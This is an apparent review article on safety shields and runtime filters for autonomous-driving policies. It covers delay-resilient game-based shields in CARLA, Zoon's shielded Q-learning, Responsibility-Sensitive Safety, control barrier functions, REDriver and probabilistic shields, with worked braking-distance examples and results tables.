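| 2 steps | 34.6 | 160.1 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 31.8 | 106.9 |
| 3 steps | 30.2 | 182.2 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 27.5 | 122.7 |

Late data made every shield more restrictive. When the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's score fell by 40% with the pre-shield, 37% with the robustness shield and 33% with the controllability shield, and interventions rose by 55%, 34% and 44% respectively. The child could be anywhere within an area around its last observed position, and that area grows with the delay, so the shield has to keep the robot further away. The first step of delay caused more than half of each fall in score.

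These percentages don't carry over to cars. The robot can outrun the child and change direction freely, while a car has momentum. The child also moves only in ways included in the model, and the shield is built for the exact delay. The experiment therefore separates the effect of late data from that of a wrong model.

The pre-shield had the highest scores at every delay but also the most interventions. It lets the robot choose among the safe moves, so the robot can pick one that leads towards the treasure. The post-shields replace an unsafe move with one that takes the robot away from danger, so the robot needs correcting less often but collects fewer treasures.

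The two post-shields performed similarly, and Cano Córdoba reports that they picked the same replacement in most states. The controllability shield intervened less often at delays of zero, one and two steps, with the largest gap at one step (95.9 against 107.5), but had no advantage at three. This may be because the researchers computed controllability only up to a delay of three steps. A shield built for that delay lets the robot enter only states that are controllable at three steps, so all of them get the top score and the scores can't be used to choose between replacements.

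## Do deterministic shields prevent collisions in CARLA?

Unlike the gridworld robot, a car in CARLA does not move exactly as its shield's model predicts. The simulator moves cars continuously, while the shield works with a finite set of positions and speeds. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their delay-resilient shields in CARLA with another car at an intersection and with pedestrians at a crosswalk. No cars collided at the intersection, and the ego car never violated the safety specification at the crosswalk.

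The driving policy was CARLA's default driver, so the experiments involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers made this driver more reckless but don't describe how. They also don't report how often it crashed without a shield, so we can't tell how many collisions the shields prevented.

### Two cars at an intersection

Two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights. The shield can override the pedal commands of one car and has to prevent a collision no matter how the other car accelerates or brakes. The shield's information about the other car is up to 1.5 seconds old.

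In the model, each car's state consists of its distance to the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and its speed, from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1. This gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 states per car and about 1.15 million for the pair. As in the lorry example, a time step lasts half a second, and each car can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or coast. With a delay of three steps, each state of the pair has 27 possible sequences of past commands, which makes about 31 million cases. Even without the delay, a third car would multiply the number of states by 1,071, to about 1.2 billion.

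The distance grid is coarse for such movements. A car coasting at 1 m/s covers half a metre per step, so if the model rounded every position to the nearest grid point, the car would never reach the crossing. Cano Córdoba and colleagues don't give their rounding rule. They rely on pessimistic assumptions about acceleration and braking to account for differences between the model and the simulator.

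Their published definition of a collision is puzzling. It counts a state as unsafe if both cars are equally far from the crossing:

p_ego = p_other

Under the formula as written, two cars on different roads count as having collided when each is 80 metres from the crossing. A car in the middle of the crossing and another 2 metres away from it would not count, although they could be touching. A sensible condition would require both cars to be in or near the crossing at the same time. Cano Córdoba's thesis gives the same formula. The formula may be shorthand for a better condition in the program, but confirming that would require checking the code. The formal guarantee covers whichever condition the code contains. The absence of collisions in CARLA is a separate finding about what the simulated cars did.

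The researchers plotted the ego car's speed over time and marked when the shield intervened. With no delay, the shield brakes once and keeps braking until the danger has passed. With longer delays, it intervenes earlier and for longer, and switches on and off several times during the same approach.

A calculation with the model's numbers shows why. Suppose the latest data put the other car 40 metres from the crossing at 10 m/s, but the data are 1.5 seconds old. If the other driver has accelerated since then, the car is now 22.75 metres away at 13 m/s. If the driver has braked, it is 27.25 metres away at 7 m/s. The shield has to allow for both cases and everything in between, so it may brake because of an acceleration that didn't happen. Half a second later, new data may show that the other driver did not accelerate, and the shield releases the brake. But the new data are also 1.5 seconds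 old, so the shield has to allow for a new worst case and may soon brake again.

In principle, the shield can also make the car speed up. According to the thesis, it replaces an unsafe command with braking if braking is safe, with coasting if braking is unsafe, and with acceleration only if both are unsafe. Both could be unsafe when the car is so close to the crossing that slowing down would leave it in the other car's path.

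Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they tested "several" safety-critical scenarios with different starting positions and speeds. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the number of scenarios or runs, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the collision rate.

### Pedestrians at a crosswalk

At the crosswalk, the model of the ego car stays the same. The model stores only a position for each pedestrian, who can move 1 metre in any direction per step. This is 2 m/s, faster than most people walk but slower than a running child.

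A state is unsafe if three conditions hold at once, where p is the distance to the crosswalk and v is the car's speed:

v > 2 m/s, |p_car − p_ped| < 5 m, and p_ped < p_car

The last condition means that the pedestrian is closer to the crosswalk than the car is. The specification therefore limits the car's speed near pedestrians but doesn't directly forbid hitting them. A car that rolls into someone at 2 m/s would not violate it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that the car never violated this specification, which is slightly weaker than reporting that it never hit a pedestrian.

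With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may have moved up to 3 metres towards the car since the last observation. At the model's braking rate, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 4 seconds and 24 metres to slow down to 2 m/s. In that time, the pedestrian could walk 8 metres towards the car, and 5 metres must remain between them. Ignoring rounding, the car has to start braking when the pedestrian is about 37 metres away, or 40 metres if the data are three steps old. In this example, the delay adds 3 metres, less than the 8 metres added by assuming the pedestrian might walk straight towards the car.

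The simulated drives show the same trend. The researchers plotted the car's speed and distance from the pedestrian for each intervention and found that the shield started braking earlier as the delay grew.

Rounding errors can leave the shield without an allowed command, as they occasionally did in these drives. In the lorry example, suppose a car at 10 m/s is 29.2 metres from the line and a shield with a 2-metre grid rounds this to 30, where the table allows coasting. Half a second later the car is 24.2 metres from the line, and the table has no entry below 25 metres. Such errors probably did no harm in CARLA because the simulated car could brake harder than the model assumed. Cano Córdoba expects a finer grid to make the errors negligible but doesn't report a test of this. Halving the distance steps in the intersection model would roughly quadruple the number of states.

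### Computing time and excessive caution

Computing the shields took between 0.8 seconds and just under three minutes on a desktop computer:

| Delay | Intersection | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s (1 step) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s (2 steps) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s (3 steps) | 167 s | 119 s |

Each step after the first multiplied the computing time by 3.5 to 3.8, while the number of command sequences tripled. These times matter little in practice because the computation is done before the drive. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the extra computing time during the drive as negligible.

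Excessive caution is a more serious problem. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba argues that planning for the worst case is the only way to get such strong guarantees, but that it can limit a car's performance too much, especially when data arrive late. Passengers may also lose trust in a car that hesitates for no visible reason. He writes that this trade-off calls into question whether deterministic shields are viable, and considers the method not yet ready for use.

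In CARLA, the shield intervenes earlier and for longer as the delay grows, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues don't report journey times or average speeds with and without the shield, so the results don't show how much performance is lost. Their only measurement of lost performance is the drop in the treasure-collecting robot's score in the gridworld.

Cano Córdoba also had to tune the model by hand. He chose pessimistic values that matched the simulator most of the time and found them good enough to enforce the specification. Every new application would need its own tuning.

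### An earlier test in Delft

In their abstract, Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim the first integration of shields in a realistic driving simulator, and the thesis repeats the claim. But Zoon (2021) had already tested two shields in CARLA, the same simulator, for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*. Zoon graduated on 28 June 2021, about two years before the Graz paper appeared, and that paper doesn't cite him. He lists five papers from 2018 to 2020 that restrict a driving policy's actions in a similar way without using the word "shielding". One of them used a racing simulator.

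Zoon wrote his shields by hand, using formulas for braking distance. The Graz researchers computed theirs by solving a safety game with delayed observations, and they may still have been the first to test shields of this kind in a realistic driving simulator.

Zoon wanted to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning without any crashes during training. He used a Double Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available command. It is called "double" because training combines two copies of the network to keep the estimates from becoming too high. Every 1.5 seconds, the network chose one of eleven pedal commands between full braking and full throttle. The reward was −1 for a collision and otherwise rose with the car's speed.

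In one scenario, the car drove on an empty, straight road and could also steer fully left or right, and leaving the road counted as a collision. In the other, the car could not steer and shared a single lane with an average of about ten other vehicles.

Both of Zoon's shields are post-shields. The network ranks its commands by estimated reward, and the shield goes down the list until it finds an acceptable one. On the empty road, both shields block all steering, so the car can't leave the road. In traffic, the two shields work differently.

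The *Safety Checking Shield* calculates where the car would be after the next 1.5 seconds if the vehicle ahead stopped on the spot. It accepts a command if the car could then still stop with more than 10 metres to spare:

d − T(v + aT/2) > (v + aT)²/(2b) + 10

Here d is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's speed, a is the acceleration that the command produces, T is the time step of 1.5 seconds, and b is the maximum braking rate. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 40 metres behind another vehicle, and can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², the limits that Zoon uses. If it coasts, 25 metres remain and it needs 16.25 metres to stop, including the margin, so the shield allows coasting. If it accelerates fully, 21.6 metres remain and it needs 23.1 metres because it is now faster, so the shield rejects full throttle and tries the next command on the list. The shield doesn't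 need to solve a game, because in a single lane the formula describes a set of states from which the car can always stop.

The *Safe Initial Policy Shield* limits how much more the network may accelerate than a cautious driving program would. For that program, Zoon used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, with a minimum gap of 30 metres plus the distance driven in 4 seconds. The limit depends on the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 10 m/s, the network may choose any command if that distance is more than about 41.5 metres. Below 16.25 metres, it may not accelerate more than the cautious program, and between these distances the permitted difference increases linearly. Zoon argues that the permitted range never includes an unsafe command, but he doesn't derive the linear increase from the braking formula, so this shield has a weaker theoretical basis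 than the Safety Checking Shield.

### Teaching the policy to avoid being overruled

As mentioned earlier, a policy trained behind a post-shield may keep proposing unsafe commands. Zoon tried two remedies.

One is to fabricate experiences. The network learns from stored records, each containing a state, a command, the resulting reward and the next state. When the shield replaces a command, the program stores a record of what happened and an invented one in which the blocked command caused a crash, earning a reward of −1 and ending the drive.

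The other remedy changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Normally, this is the average squared error of the network's estimates. Zoon added a second term:

Loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Oᵢ · exp(βŷᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βŷⱼ)

For each of the n commands, ŷᵢ is the network's estimate and yᵢ is the value it should have had. Oᵢ is 1 if the shield would block the command and 0 if it wouldn't. The fraction is large when a command has a high estimate compared with the others, so the network pays a penalty for rating blocked commands highly. The constants λ and β set the size of the penalty and how sharply it responds to differences between the estimates. (This λ has nothing to do with the threshold of a probabilistic shield.)

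Zoon compared these remedies in traffic, using the Safety Checking Shield. For each method he trained five policies and tested each of them in 100 drives of up to 30 seconds. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the five policies:

| Training method | Shield during the test | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated experiences | off | 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
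| Altered loss | off | 0.0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 |
| No remedy | off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 |
| No remedy | on | 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.7 |

Without a remedy, the policies learned that speed brings reward but not that it can cause collisions. By the end of training, the shield was replacing about a third of their commands. When Zoon switched it off, the cars crashed about once per kilometre on average, though the rate varied widely between the five policies.

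With either remedy, the cars didn't crash even without the shield. The altered loss gave the highest speed, but in one training run the calculation broke down and the network learned nothing. Zoon replaced that run, so the 7.0 m/s average excludes it. He used fabricated experiences for his other tests because they worked more reliably.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found something similar in environments where the agent can observe only part of the state. Agents initially trained with a shield stayed safe afterwards. The researchers suggest eventually switching off a shield that is too cautious, but this gives up the formal guarantee.

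### Collisions and speed with the Delft shields

Unlike the Graz researchers, Zoon tested the driving policy without a shield. During training, neither of his shields allowed a collision in either scenario. The unshielded network crashed often at first, and Zoon estimates that a real car training this way would have collided within a few hundred metres at best.

He then tested the finished policies with the shields switched off, again with five policies per method and 100 drives each. The shielded networks had trained with fabricated experiences. The table also includes the cautious driving programs on which the Safe Initial Policy Shield relies:

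| Policy | Empty road: collisions per km | Empty road: speed (m/s) | Traffic: collisions per km | Traffic: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without a shield | 0.0 | 22.6 ± 0.8 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.5 |
| Network trained with Safety Checking Shield | 0.0 | 22.4 ± 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| Network trained with Safe Initial Policy Shield | 0.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |
| Cautious driving program | 0.0 | 10.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 ± 0.1 |

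The results in traffic are more informative about safety than those on the empty road, where a shield that blocks all steering can't fail and the unshielded network also learned to drive straight. Zoon suggests the shielded networks learned to avoid collisions better because the shield intervened more often than an unshielded car crashed, which gave them more bad examples to learn from.

The shielded policies were slightly faster in traffic, but Zoon considers the difference too small to draw conclusions from. The test is also fairly small, since 500 drives of 30 seconds at 6 m/s cover at most about 90 kilometres.

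The conditions were also favourable. The program took exact positions and speeds from the simulator instead of using sensors, and an intern at the research institute TNO had measured how the virtual car, a Tesla Model 3, responded to each pedal command. Every drive started with enough room to stop. Zoon excluded irregular events, such as a child running into the road, and dropped a planned scenario with several lanes for lack of time.

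In one drive towards a stationary vehicle 140 metres ahead, the network trained without a shield came within 50 metres and then alternated between throttle and brake at every step. It was still about 40 metres away when the drive ended. The policy trained with the Safety Checking Shield approached more smoothly. These were single drives, so they don't show which method is better.

Zoon's shields did not noticeably slow the car down, whereas Cano Córdoba worries that worst-case shields are too cautious. The contrast probably comes largely from their different models. With Zoon's braking rate of 8 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 6.25 metres. In the Graz model, where the brakes are deliberately weak, it needs 25 metres. In a single lane, the worst thing the vehicle ahead can do is stop, and slow vehicles stop within a few metres, so planning for it requires little extra caution. At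 an intersection, the other car may speed up or hang back, and the shield has to leave room for both, using data that may be 1.5 seconds old.

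## Which other deterministic filters guard a driving policy?

Zoon's Safety Checking Shield needed only a formula for braking distance, without a grid or a safety game. Other deterministic filters also work directly with continuous positions and speeds and run their calculations during the drive. They handle busy roads more easily than a safety game does, but they usually rely on stronger assumptions about other road users or give weaker guarantees.

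### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their argument starts with a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. It cannot stop another car from swerving into it, and a rule against ever getting into that position would prevent it from driving at all.

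RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others, but it does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues translate it into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

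The first rule becomes a formula for the gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even accelerate during that time, and then it brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking rate it can be sure of, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

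Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it responds. By then it has reached 16 m/s and needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops after 14.06 metres. The safe gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one and the gap shrinks until both stop, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If the rear car braked harder, the gap could be smallest at some time in between, and the formula would not apply.

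When the gap falls below d_min, RSS prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must not set off while the gap is too short. An induction proof shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. Each dangerous episode begins with a gap just long enough for the rear car to stop, so it ends without a collision, and the next episode begins under the same conditions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that the rules prevent collisions in the direction of the lane, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

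For the stationary lorry, with the car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², the RSS formula gives 35.5 metres, the same distance below which the game-based shield forbids acceleration. RSS is stricter after that point. If the car coasts past 35.5 metres, its response time ends at 30.5 metres and it must brake, whereas the game-based shield would let it coast for another half second.

The guarantee depends on the parameters. If the front car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops almost 3 metres earlier than expected, and the rear car can hit it despite following every rule. A higher value of b_f protects against this but requires a longer gap. In the extreme case, the rear car assumes the front car could stop on the spot, and the gap grows to 39.75 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption. Zoon could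 make the same assumption because his cars were slow and had strong brakes. Because the parameters determine what each driver may expect of the others, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

RSS handles many road users by calculating separately, for each one, how much the ego car may accelerate, and then applying the strictest limit. An extra car therefore adds only one more calculation, whereas it would multiply the number of states in a safety game. This works only because the rules never contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the need to slow down for a braking car in front.

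### RSS inside CARLA

CARLA includes RSS as an optional feature for Linux. CARLA's *RSS* documentation describes two parts. The RssSensor receives exact data about the ego car's surroundings from the simulator, checks the ego car against each nearby road user, and combines the results into limits on acceleration. It covers intersections and pedestrians as well as cars in a lane. The RssRestrictor adjusts the throttle, brake and steering to respect those limits, which makes it a post-shield.

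RSS can also act earlier, inside the planner. Intel's *FAQ* on the software library behind the CARLA feature describes this use in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The planner can then take the distance rules into account while it compares possible manoeuvres, instead of having its commands overruled afterwards.

In CARLA, the RssRestrictor can't always produce the braking that RSS requires. RSS works with accelerations, but CARLA's cars are controlled only through the positions of the pedals and steering wheel, and how hard a car brakes depends on its mass and its brakes. The proof for the safe gap assumes that the car brakes at b_r, so it applies to a simulated drive only if the RssRestrictor achieves that rate. For sideways corrections, the RssRestrictor can only steer back towards the direction of the lane. The CARLA documentation explains how to use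 the feature but gives no collision rates with and without it.

### Control barrier functions

Under RSS, the car may drive as it likes until the gap becomes too short, and then it has to brake. A control barrier function instead tightens the limit gradually. The designers choose a function h that measures the car's safety margin and is zero or positive in every state that they want to allow. The filter accepts a command only if

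dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the command changes the margin and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the condition holds throughout the drive, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so a margin that starts at or above zero never becomes negative.

In the lorry example, a suitable margin is the distance that would remain after full braking:

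h = d − v²/4

If the car accelerates at u (negative for braking), the distance d shrinks at rate v while the braking distance grows at rate v·u/2. The condition then becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ 2(αh/v − 1)

The table compares this limit with the commands that the game-based shield allows at 10 m/s, using α = 1 per second:

| Distance to the line | Margin h | Highest acceleration under the barrier function | Game-based shield |
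|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 2 m/s² | accelerate, coast, brake |
| 35 m | 10 m | 0 | coast, brake |
| 32 m | 7 m | −0.6 m/s² | coast, brake |
| 28 m | 3 m | −1.4 m/s² | brake |
| 25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | brake |

The barrier function restricts the car earlier but requires gentler braking. A larger α has the opposite effect. With α = 2, the car may coast until it is 30 metres from the line.

When a command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest one that satisfies it. Suppose the policy asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 32 metres. The filter solves

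minimise (u − 1)² subject to −2 ≤ u ≤ −0.6

and the answer is −0.6, so the car brakes gently. If the policy had chosen to brake at 1 m/s², the filter would not have changed anything. When the filter also controls the steering and has to consider several road users, each road user adds its own inequality. If the inequalities are linear in the commands, this is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve many times a second. But the inequalities can conflict, and if no command satisfies them all, the guarantee no longer holds.

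For a car following another one, the designers can add the front car's shortest stopping distance to the margin:

h = d + v_f²/(2b_f) − v²/(2b)

This is the RSS comparison of stopping distances without the response time. If the front car brakes at b_f, the distance it travels cancels the reduction in its stopping distance, so the limit on the ego car's acceleration has the same form as before. The filter can therefore account for the worst expected braking, but only if its designers build that case into h.

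Choosing h is the difficult part. If h were just the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, which the pedals can't alter immediately. A fast car near the line would then have no acceptable command, for the same reason that a next-step collision check fails. The safety-game algorithm accounts for the car's momentum automatically, but the designers of a barrier function have to supply a formula that does so. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, note that such functions can be hard to construct when the unsafe areas are not known in advance. They list satellites among the systems on which engineers have used this method.

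The proof also assumes that the filter updates the command continuously. With α = 2, a car 35 metres from the line at 10 m/s may accelerate at the full 2 m/s². After half a second at that acceleration, it is 29.75 metres away at 11 m/s and needs 30.25 metres to stop. The filter has to update much more often than every half second or include an extra margin. A safety game doesn't have this problem because its model includes the time step.

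### Repairing a plan that would break the law

A car can avoid every collision and still run a red light. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that enforces traffic laws as well. It checks the planned trajectory, a list of future positions and speeds, before the control software turns it into pedal and steering commands. This is called runtime enforcement because the filter corrects the system's behaviour while it runs.

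The laws are written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One rule requires a car that is within 2 metres of the stop line at a red light, and isn't turning right, to slow to less than 0.5 m/s within three seconds. REDriver gives each plan a score for how far it is from breaking such a rule. For a speed limit of 90 km/h and a planned top speed of 85, the score is 5. (Sun and colleagues call this score robustness, but it is unrelated to the robustness in Cano Córdoba's shields.)

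In one of their examples, the car is 44 metres from the stop line, and the plan puts it 8.15 metres before the line after six seconds and 0.75 metres past it after eight, when the light will be red. REDriver repairs the plan in four steps:

1. It finds the first moment at which the score falls below a trigger level θ, here 10. The scores at zero, two, four and six seconds are 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15, so it chooses six seconds.
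2. It calculates how strongly each planned quantity affects the score at that moment. The distance to the stop line has an effect of 0.5 per metre, while the effect of speed is almost zero.
3. It divides the missing 3.85 points by 0.5, which gives 7.7 metres, and moves the planned position back by that distance.
4. It checks that the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it halves the change until the score improves.

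The score at six seconds rises to 13.85. But the plan for eight seconds stays the same, so the car would still end up past the line. It would also have to cover 3.3 metres in one two-second interval and 16.6 metres in the next. REDriver treats the planner as a black box and doesn't adjust the other values to match. It relies on Apollo to keep producing new plans, which REDriver can then check and repair.

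Sun and colleagues tested REDriver with Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. They chose three junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light law and ran each setting 100 times. The table shows how many runs complied with the law:

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best θ | REDriver, θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

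The best values of θ were between 0.6 and 0.9. At 1.0, REDriver also changed many lawful plans, because lawful plans often score exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, it altered 3.6% of plans at θ = 0.9 and 43% at θ = 1.0. The best results are somewhat optimistic, since Sun and colleagues picked them from 13 settings on the same test scenarios. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes caused Apollo to issue an emergency stop command, which overrides any repaired plan.

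These figures measure obedience to traffic law and are weak evidence about collisions. At the first two junctions, Apollo failed because it hesitated at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on. At the double-lined junction, this cut the average journey time from 71 to 45 seconds. A filter can therefore make a car either less or more cautious.

REDriver also relies on accurate sensor data and on Apollo's predictions of what other road users will do. If a pedestrian does something Apollo hasn't predicted, the repaired plan may be unsafe, although a higher θ leaves more room for such errors. Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

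### Switching to a backup controller

Runtime assurance temporarily replaces the whole driving policy instead of correcting a single command or plan. A monitor tracks an untrusted controller and switches to a simpler backup controller when necessary. The main difficulty is deciding when to switch.

Like the next-step check in the lorry example, a filter can react too late if it lets the untrusted controller continue as long as a prediction shows no unsafe state within the next few seconds. Miller and colleagues found such failures in simulations with vehicle and aircraft models.

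A monitor can guarantee safety by switching to its backup controller before the car leaves the recoverable set, the safe states from which that controller can keep the car safe for ever. This set can't be larger than the winning region, the states from which the car can stay safe if it may use any sequence of commands. If the backup controller in the lorry example brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s instead of 25, so it has to take over much earlier.

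Switching at the edge of this set can be needlessly strict, because the untrusted controller might have returned to safety by itself. Miller and colleagues therefore trained the switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for unsafe states. The learned rule was safe in all their test scenarios and often let the untrusted controller drive for more than 50% longer than the older rules. Their theorem guarantees safety if training finds the best possible switching rule, but training a neural network may not find it.

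*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) applies the switching idea to a car's whole journey. A car may drive safely but skip a required stop, enter a forbidden zone or run out of fuel before it reaches its destination. A monitor predicts the result of the planner's command several steps ahead. At each step it checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision, the position on the road and whether the car can still complete its mission. If any check fails, a backup controller takes over, keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

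The monitor was tested in highway-env, a simulator for decisions in motorway traffic, with deliberately faulty mission commands. In 108 runs per method, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs without a monitor and in 73% with the new one. An existing backup system that checks only driving safety also reached 44%, which is unsurprising because it doesn't check for mission faults. The new monitor took 0.08 milliseconds per step.

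Of the 30 runs that still failed with the new monitor, 24 involved a driving-safety failure, and the backup controller had been active in all 30. Tsai and Hariri blame the backup controller's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic. Their monitor checks what would happen if the car carried out the planner's command, but not whether the backup controller could recover afterwards, so it lacks the recoverable set that a guarantee would require.

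When the monitor predicted one step ahead, the car completed 52% of its missions and the backup took over about 17 times per run. With four steps, the car completed 72% and the backup took over about five times. Predicting six or eight steps ahead brought almost no further improvement. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

### How they compare with a game-based shield

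The filters differ most in what they assume about other road users:

| Filter | Assumed behaviour of others | Calculation during the drive | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based shield | any move in the model | table lookup | no collision in the finite model |
| RSS | reasonable behaviour within set limits | one check per road user | the car doesn't cause a crash |
| Control barrier function | whatever the designers build into h | a small optimisation problem | the margin never becomes negative |
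| REDriver | Apollo's prediction | under 2.5 ms on average | none against collisions |
| Tsai and Hariri's monitor | the monitor's prediction | 0.08 ms per step | none |

RSS and barrier functions use continuous values, so they avoid rounding errors in the car's position and speed. They also avoid the long computation before the drive. But someone has to find the right formula for each type of situation, which is much harder at an intersection than in a single lane.

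RSS can be more cautious than a game-based shield, even though it expects only reasonable behaviour from others. In the lorry example, where both use the same braking rate, the game-based shield lets the car coast for longer. Its caution in CARLA came largely from the pessimistic assumptions in its model. Designers could use the milder assumptions of RSS in a safety game, for example by limiting how hard the other car may brake. The shield would then intervene less often, but it would no longer protect against a driver who exceeds those limits.

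## When does a probabilistic shield block an action?

A game-based shield brakes for a lorry that might pull onto the crossing, however unlikely that is. A probabilistic shield takes into account how likely the lorry is to pull out. The shield blocks an action when the chance of staying safe afterwards is too low, and designers can define "too low" in several ways.

### The chance of staying safe

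For every state and action, the shield needs the chance that the car avoids all unsafe states for the next k steps if it takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step.

Write Q_k(s, a) for this number and V_k(s) for the best chance that any action offers in state s. In unsafe states V is always 0. In safe states V₀ is 1, and for larger k

Q_k(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′

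V_k(s) = the largest Q_k(s, a) over all actions a

A program computes V₁ from V₀, then V₂ from V₁, and so on up to Vₖ. This procedure is called value iteration, and computing such probabilities from a model is called probabilistic model checking. Value iteration averages over all the surroundings' possible moves, weighted by probability, whereas the algorithm for safety games uses only the worst move.

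Suppose the car is again in front of the clear crossing, 29.5 metres from the line and travelling at 10 m/s. In each half second, a lorry pulls onto the crossing with probability 0.02 and then stays there. The car collides if it passes the line after the lorry arrives and is safe if it passes before. k is 20 steps, which gives the car time to stop or get across.

If the car brakes, it can still stop whatever the lorry does, so its chance of staying safe is 1. If it accelerates, it can no longer stop in time, and its safest option is then to keep accelerating, which takes it past the line in the fifth step. Until then the lorry has four opportunities to pull out, so the car's chance of staying safe is 0.98⁴, or about 0.922. If the car coasts for a step, it is then 24.5 metres from the line, half a metre less than it needs to stop. Even if it then accelerates, it needs six steps in total to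 pass the line, and its chance of staying safe falls to 0.98⁵, or about 0.904.

Value iteration finds these numbers by working backwards. When the lorry has one opportunity left, the chance is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. One step earlier it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.960, and so on.

The deterministic shield allows only braking here. A probabilistic shield that requires at least a 0.9 chance of staying safe allows all three commands. At 0.91, it allows braking and accelerating but not coasting, because spending longer in front of the crossing is riskier than getting across quickly.

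The number of steps matters as much as the required chance. With k = 4, all three commands would score 1, because the car can't reach the line within four steps. The shield would then fail in the same way as the filter that checks only the next step for a collision.

Designers can also drop the limit and consider all future steps, with the program repeating the calculation until the values hardly change. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) warn in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this gives only a lower bound on the risk, since after n rounds the program has counted only the accidents within n steps. A shield needs an upper bound, and they list several newer algorithms that provide one.

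All these calculations require a complete model with its probabilities. (Probabilistic logic shields do without one but typically look only one or a few steps ahead, as Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*.)

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Once the shield has these chances, it compares them with a threshold λ between 0 and 1. The absolute test allows an action if its chance of staying safe is at least λ:

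Q_k(s, a) ≥ λ

The relative test, which the car-park shield in the next section uses, allows an action if its chance is at least λ times the best one available:

Q_k(s, a) ≥ λ · V_k(s)

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the best action in some state has a 0.75 chance of staying safe. The absolute test requires a chance of at least 0.6, while the relative test requires only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. An action with a 0.5 chance of staying safe therefore passes the relative test but fails the absolute one. The relative test is never stricter than the absolute test, because the best chance can't exceed 1. When the best chance is 1, as in the lorry example, the two tests agree.

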